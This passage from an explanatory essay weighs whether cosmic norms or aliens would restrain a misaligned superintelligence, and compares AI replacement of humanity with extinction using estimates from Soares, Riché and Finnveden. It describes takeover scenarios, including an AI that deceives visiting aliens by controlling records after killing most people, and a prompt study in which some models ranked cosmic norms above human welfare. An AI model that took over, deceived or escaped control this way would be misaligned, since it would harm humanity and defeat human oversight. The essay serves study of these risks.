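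People might benefit from such a bargain. Suppose A is a misaligned AI on Earth that wants paperclips, and B is an AI in another galaxy that serves its makers and wishes other living things well. A could spare humanity, expecting B to make some paperclips in return. A would give up very little, but it would have to care about paperclips it will never see, accept evidential reasoning, and believe that an AI with such different values reasons much as it does. An AI that cared only about its own reward would gain nothing from B.

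### Weak points in the argument

Cosmic norms can restrain a superintelligence only if five conditions are met. Advanced civilisations must be rational enough for others to predict them. Some must be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about places they do not control. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance that all five are met is 17 per cent.

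The first condition is less certain than it seems. Octopuses solve problems well without building anything like human technology, and alien minds might be well suited to their own surroundings but very hard for others to model. Not every powerful civilisation would want to influence distant regions, either. Some might care only about their own territory. Others might shut down for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, and so have no part in agreements made in the meantime.

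A norm differs from an order in that it lasts because many parties expect one another to follow it. If one civilisation is far stronger than the rest and imposes its wishes, the others may be wise to obey, but Bostrom's moral comparison with considerate passengers no longer fits. It is also unclear why making a world should give simulators authority over what is right within it.

A superintelligence could reason about aliens better than humans can, but reasoning alone may not tell it whether they exist or what they want. A 17 per cent chance that powerful aliens exist could still affect its behaviour if it knew how to please them. But suppose it sees a 9 per cent chance that they exist and want humans spared, and an 8 per cent chance that they exist and want humans replaced by something more useful. These possibilities nearly cancel out, so they give it little reason to treat people well.

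### Do current models defer to cosmic norms?

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, an online research project, tested whether written instructions could make language models defer to such norms. AI-written delegates representing six outlooks, including Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the cosmic host, amended a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. One version set confidence in the cosmic host at 10 per cent and another at 90 per cent. Models then faced 30 dilemmas, with or without a constitution to read, and chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

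Google's Gemini models were the easiest of the leading closed models to influence. Gemini 3 Pro put cosmic norms first in 18 per cent of its answers without a constitution, in about 3 per cent with the 10 per cent version and in 35 per cent with the 90 per cent version. The figure rose to about 43 per cent with a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only advice to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents, so mentions of aliens were not the only cause of the effect.

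Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, moved only 3 percentage points towards cosmic norms under the 90 per cent constitution. GPT-5.1 moved away from them, perhaps because that constitution also prioritised preventing severe suffering, which the model already favoured.

Most models answered each dilemma only three times, so a change of 3 points is about three answers out of 90. AIs wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction and myth, and the tested models may have recognised the kind of story instead of thinking the problem through. The constitutions were only part of the prompt, and training a model on one might have a stronger or different effect. Above all, a model gives up nothing by choosing an answer to a story, whereas a superintelligence would have to give up real power. The project lists games meant to test whether the constitutions change what models do, but gives no results for them.

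### Sparing aliens but not people

In the dilemmas, following cosmic norms often meant putting human welfare second, and the same could happen with a real superintelligence. It might leave every alien galaxy alone because aliens could retaliate, but still take the Earth from humans, who could not. Bostrom suggests that the host might let its members use part of the resources they control for their own purposes. The host might consider the solar system a reasonable share.

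Aliens also wouldn't necessarily prefer an AI aligned with humans. Bostrom points out that if failed attempts at alignment usually produce AIs with the same goal, the host may consist mostly of such AIs. They might then hope that humanity fails too, because that would produce another AI with their goal. Silent rulers might stop an aligned superintelligence as readily as a misaligned one, since either could become a rival. A dark-forest attack on Earth would kill the people along with the AI.

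The reciprocity rule in the proposed broadcast is an exception, because it makes an AI's standing with aliens depend on how it treated its makers. Civilisations that feared their own AIs would have good reason to adopt such a rule. But it would be hard to enforce, because by the time aliens reached Earth, the AI would have controlled all the records for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. It could have killed nearly everyone and kept a few thousand contented people to show visitors.

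## How good would it be if a rival's values prevailed instead?

A rival that stops a superintelligence gets to use some or all of the resources the superintelligence would have taken. People gain from this only if the rival would use them better. The rival might be an AI that serves another group of humans, one that serves the aliens who built it, or one that serves nobody.

### An AI that serves other people

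Suppose the winner faithfully serves a foreign government. People who disagree bitterly about politics still share many basic values. Nearly everyone wants health, friends and safe children, and dislikes pain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition builds on these shared values. It means roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky would base it on all living humans, weighted equally.

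In the discussion of Nate Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), one participant predicts that starting from their own brain alone would give the same result as starting from everyone's. They would want other people's wishes to count anyway, and their selfish wants would use up almost none of the universe. With 10²² stars in reach, a ruler who kept 99.9999 per cent of them could still give every other living person more than a million stars.

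A ruler who wants possessions can easily be this generous, but one who wants obedience, revenge or a single religion for everyone is less likely to be, because no number of stars would satisfy those wants. In the past, tyrants have died, lost wars or lost the loyalty of the soldiers and officials who carried out their orders. A superintelligence could cure a tyrant's ageing, win the wars and replace the soldiers and officials. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that a distribution of power or a set of values may well become effectively permanent within our lifetimes. This could go badly even if the rulers weren't cruel, since a European government that had fixed its values forever in 1700 would have kept slavery and spread it to other planets.

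In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the possibility that a future's value is the product of several factors. Suppose ten things matter, such as how a society treats animals and digital minds, and the society gets each of them 80 per cent right. Averaging the ten scores would make the future 80 per cent as good as it could be, but multiplying them would make it only 11 per cent as good, and a zero for any one of them would make it worthless.

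No group can be confident of getting all ten right, so how many people keep a say may matter more than which country wins. It would probably be better if the winning AI served a broad foreign democracy than a small clique at home.

### Soares's ranking

Soares compares four scenarios:

1. Humans solve alignment and build a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want.
2. Humans somehow never build a superintelligence.
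3. Aliens who solved alignment arrive tomorrow and take over.
4. Humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

He expects each to be much worse than the one before, though he is least sure that aliens would do worse than unaided humans. An AI that obeys a dictator does not fit neatly anywhere on the list. It would count as misaligned by his definition, because it would not do what people in general would ideally want.

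He also sorts outcomes into seven classes and gives odds for each, which he calls very rough and unstable. The table converts his odds for the second scenario into percentages. "The region" means everything Earth could reach before the expansion of space or a well-defended alien border blocked the way.

| Outcome | Definition | Chance if humans never build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value | 3% |
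| Weak utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | 15% |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 42% |
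| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0% |

These odds are mostly about aliens. Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping the region, with a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would take it and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. He guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

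Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped both aliens and humans. Humans came to care about strangers partly because their ancestors lived in groups and could not calculate exactly which favours would benefit their own genes. Some aliens may have a similar history. AIs do not, because developers select them for being good at tasks. Soares is about 90 per cent sure that, of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs produced at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at only a quarter to a third, if his understanding of consciousness is broadly right.

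One reader asked whether the ranking was true by definition, since "misaligned" already means bad. The reply was that misaligned AIs could still differ enormously, from doing nearly what people want to filling space with worthless objects. Another reader asked whose values decide what counts as good. Soares's co-author on the essay had used concrete examples to distinguish the outcomes, and the answer was that readers should judge them by their own values. Two people could then agree on what aliens would do and still rank them differently. The same reader complained that this combines two questions, what will happen and what is worth having, and makes it hard to discuss either.

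### When sincere morals clash

Soares expects conscious aliens to produce the best and worst of the futures humans do not control, because a future can be wonderful or terrible only if somebody experiences it. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a spaceship crew meets two conscious species at once.

The first species, the Babyeaters, have far more children than they can feed, and eat most of them even though the children are conscious. A parent who spared its own children would be cheating everyone else, so Babyeaters regard the practice as the heart of morality. They are honest and loyal, and they sincerely want humans to adopt the practice. The second species, the Superhappies, share one another's pleasure and cannot bear pain. The Babyeaters horrify them, but so do humans, who let their children suffer.

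The Superhappies are by far the strongest, and they propose that all three species change. Babyeaters would eat only children who were not yet conscious. Humans would no longer feel pain, embarrassment or heartbreak. Humans and Superhappies would start eating unconscious babies, to give the Babyeaters' values some weight. In one ending, the humans accept. In the other, they blow up an inhabited star system to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people.

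The proposed values handshake would prevent a war, but the strongest party sets the terms, and the humans would have to become people they do not want to be. The story is also a warning against assuming that any moral alien is a better winner than a machine without morals. A superintelligence serving the Babyeaters could fill galaxies with suffering children, while one that made only paperclips might leave nobody to suffer.

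### Does evolution push aliens towards our values?

In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, Buhler (2023) argues that people can study what aliens would value, and that this seems no harder than modelling how aliens spread. Biologists and psychologists already ask which traits evolution would produce anywhere. Buhler wants to know whether a meeting with aliens would end in a deal or a war, and whether humans or aliens would make better use of this part of the universe. If aliens are likely to neglect something valuable, humans could concentrate on that.

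One reader replied that a superintelligence from Earth would be much better than people at inferring what aliens want. That is a good reason to leave the diplomacy to it, but people have to decide which dangers to work on before they have its help. The same reader pointed out that thinkers in the 1970s expected aliens to be very different from what thinkers expect today, and that both sets of expectations are largely guesswork.

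The main reason to expect shared values is that a species must cooperate extensively to travel between stars. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) adds that as extra resources become less useful to their owner, giving or trading them away becomes easier. This second argument applies only to civilisations that are easily satisfied.

Maxime Riché makes a more detailed case in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025). He considers only the people or aliens who most influence what their civilisation does in space, who on Earth might be the ten or ten thousand most influential people in AI. To get into that position, they have to come out ahead in a series of contests:

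- **Chemistry:** life based on carbon and water probably spreads soonest.
- **Planets:** only some stay habitable and varied enough for billions of years.
- **Species:** the winner is probably a large-brained, social land animal that learns from others.
- **Regions and countries:** large populations, good transport, science and economic freedom all help.
- **Companies:** those that dominate digital markets can afford to build the most powerful AI.

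Each contest removes some possibilities, so the winners should resemble one another more than aliens in general do. Riché also starts from the principle of mediocrity, under which we should assume humans are typical unless we have evidence that they are unusual. He thinks our forecasts of the distant future are so uncertain that only a very strong human peculiarity should move us far from that assumption.

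Every likely winner on this list resembles the winner on Earth, the only example we have. The contests also select for success much more than for kindness. Chimpanzees and bonobos share a planet, the same chemistry and nearly all of their evolutionary history. Yet Brian Tomasik, quoted in Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), suggests that a civilisation descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than ours and one descended from chimpanzees much less so.

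Tomasik thinks that a random replacement would probably be less compassionate than humans, because humans happen to value compassion a lot. Simon Knutsson objected that a species would have to cooperate to settle space, so the successful ones should be relatively peaceful. Tomasik replied that dictatorship or fierce loyalty to one's own group could also keep the peace, though neither would help outsiders.

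DiGiovanni, also quoted by Riché, points out that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Many aliens may have impartial concern for others if it comes from rational reflection, but few may if it depends on an accident of culture.

If the value of a future is a product of several factors, as MacAskill suggests, modest differences in values become more serious. Aliens could agree with humans on nine out of ten important things and still lose nearly all the possible value because of the tenth, though humans might be the ones who get it wrong.

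### An AI that serves nobody

Unlike aliens, a misaligned AI from Earth would have learned from human writing. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to give them legal rights and some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values. He considers the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

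If he is right, it may be a mistake to count a future run by misaligned AI as worthless. But an AI could understand a moral concept without acting on it. Lukas Finnveden adds that an AI that has taken over is not representative of AIs in general. Its developers probably trained it to obey people and not to disempower them, so the training must have partly failed. A takeover is also more likely to succeed if the AI is willing to lie, steal and kill.

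Human survival alone would not make such a future good. Forethought considers an AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas. Forethought counts this as an existential catastrophe even though humans have not gone extinct.

### What would aliens recover if humanity died out?

Soares writes that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away, human extinction would waste all the stellar fuel within that distance. But aliens who kept expanding at half the speed of light would reach our part of the universe in about a billion years, when most of its stars would still be shining.

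Riché's Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, the general form of this idea, is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most of the resources within humanity's reach whether or not humans do. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a civilisation from Earth would create about as much value per unit of resources as the others would. If both are true, the universe would be almost as valuable without human settlement.

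Riché's best estimate is that other civilisations would recover 84 per cent of the resources that humanity would otherwise claim. A more conservative estimate, based on Finnveden's work, is 64 per cent.

Finnveden estimates that aliens would get to 95 per cent of the reachable universe first, leaving 5 per cent for Earth. If nobody from Earth came, aliens would eventually take 64 per cent of that share, or 3.2 per cent of the reachable universe, and the other 1.8 per cent would stay empty forever.

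So humanity would add only 1.8 per cent to what is settled, though that addition would still contain about as many stars as 700 million Milky Ways.

The 84 per cent is Riché's reading of a graph from Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Riché estimated the share that nobody else would recover at 18 per cent by eye and 16 per cent by measuring the graph's areas, which leaves 84 per cent. Accounting for stars that burn out before the aliens arrive would reduce the recovered share to perhaps 79 per cent.

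### Why the estimate depends on decision theory

Both estimates give extra weight to crowded universes. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be nearly empty or crowded. In the nearly empty one, humanity would take 100 units of resources that nobody else would ever take. In the crowded one, humanity would take 5 units, 4.5 of which aliens would otherwise take.

Under causal decision theory, only humanity's own share counts. That share averages 52.5 units, of which aliens would otherwise recover 2.25, or about 4 per cent, so the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis fails.

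Suppose that the crowded universe contains 1,000 exact copies of humanity, far apart, and the empty universe contains only one. Under evidential decision theory, humanity should count its copies' shares as well as its own, so in the crowded universe its choice covers 5,000 units, of which aliens would recover 4,500.

| | Units humanity and its copies would take | Units aliens would otherwise recover |
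|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 100 | 0 |
| Crowded universe | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Both, with equal weight | 5,100 | 4,500, or 88% |

Only the weights given to the two universes have changed. Someone who prefers causal decision theory but accepts the self-indication assumption would also get 88 per cent, because that assumption makes the crowded universe a thousand times as likely. Without either idea, Riché puts the recovered share below 50 per cent on Cook's figures and below 1 per cent on Finnveden's.

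The copies also have to be rare enough not to be one another's neighbours. If our choice were also evidence about what the aliens next door would do, deciding to stay at home would suggest that they would stay at home too, and nobody would recover anything.

If humans died out but other animals survived, a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion or so years that the planet can still support complex life. MacAskill, quoted by Riché, says one could reasonably put the chance of this at 90 per cent. Toby Ord replied that humans are more likely than not to be alone in the part of the universe they can affect.

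### Extinction compared with replacement by AI

Nuclear war, an engineered disease and a misaligned AI could each kill everyone. If humanity died out and left no AI, aliens would settle much of the space that humans would have settled, but a misaligned AI would take all of that space for itself.

With Finnveden's figures, the reachable universe divides up like this:

| | Held by humanity | Held by a misaligned AI | Held by aliens | Empty |
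|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity builds an aligned AI | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Humanity dies out and leaves no AI | 0% | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| A misaligned AI replaces humanity | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Suppose for now that aliens would use their resources as well as humans would, and that the AI's future would be worthless. Extinction then loses the value of 1.8 parts, while replacement loses the value of all 5, nearly three times as much. With Riché's 84 per cent, replacement is about six times as bad as extinction. If there are no aliens, the two are equally bad, because the space is worthless whether it stays empty or the AI takes it.

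More generally, let r be the share of humanity's resources that aliens would recover. Let a be the value they would create with each unit, and m the value a misaligned AI would create, where humans would create 1. Replacement is worse than extinction if

m < r × a

If aliens would recover 84 per cent of the resources but use them only half as well as humans, r × a is 0.42, so extinction would lose 58 per cent of the value. An AI whose values were worthless would lose all of it, but an AI of the kind Barnett expects, with m at 0.5 or more, would lose at most half, making it a better successor than the aliens.

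Riché guesses that aliens would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as humans, but gives an 80 per cent range of 25 to 200 per cent. If aliens recovered 84 per cent of the resources humans would have used, human extinction would lose 79 per cent of the value at the bottom of that range. At the top, aliens would create more value than humans would have.

These figures cover only distant space. They leave out the eight billion people whom either disaster could kill, and the future they and their descendants would lose on Earth. People can also improve what their descendants do with the stars, but they have no such influence over aliens. Humanity's survival would therefore still matter even if the average alien future were as good as the average human one.

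The comparison still affects which dangers matter most to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. In one of Riché's examples, humanity has an even chance of building an aligned AI, a misaligned one has an even chance of settling space, and aliens would replace three quarters of the value that humanity's civilisation could be expected to create. Riché then compares the value of moving one percentage point of probability from a worse outcome to a better one:

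| Change | If aliens replace nothing | If aliens replace three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation from Earth settles space with an aligned AI instead of a misaligned one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A civilisation from Earth settles space instead of nobody from Earth doing so | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays out of space instead of settling it | 0 | 0.50 |

Preventing extinction becomes much less valuable in this example, while work on alignment keeps its full value. The last row describes what Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety. Developers would train early AIs to prefer staying out of space, and remove that preference later if the AIs proved willing to accept correction. If one escaped control before then, it might still kill everyone on Earth, but it would leave the galaxies to the aliens.

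An AI that escaped control might not have learned this preference properly either. It would also have a reason to abandon the preference, because an expanding rival could easily attack an AI that stayed at home. But some misaligned AIs might leave the galaxies alone without any such training, because killing everyone is easier than surviving afterwards. An AI that destroyed humanity before it had robots to run its power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, and aliens would get the space after all.
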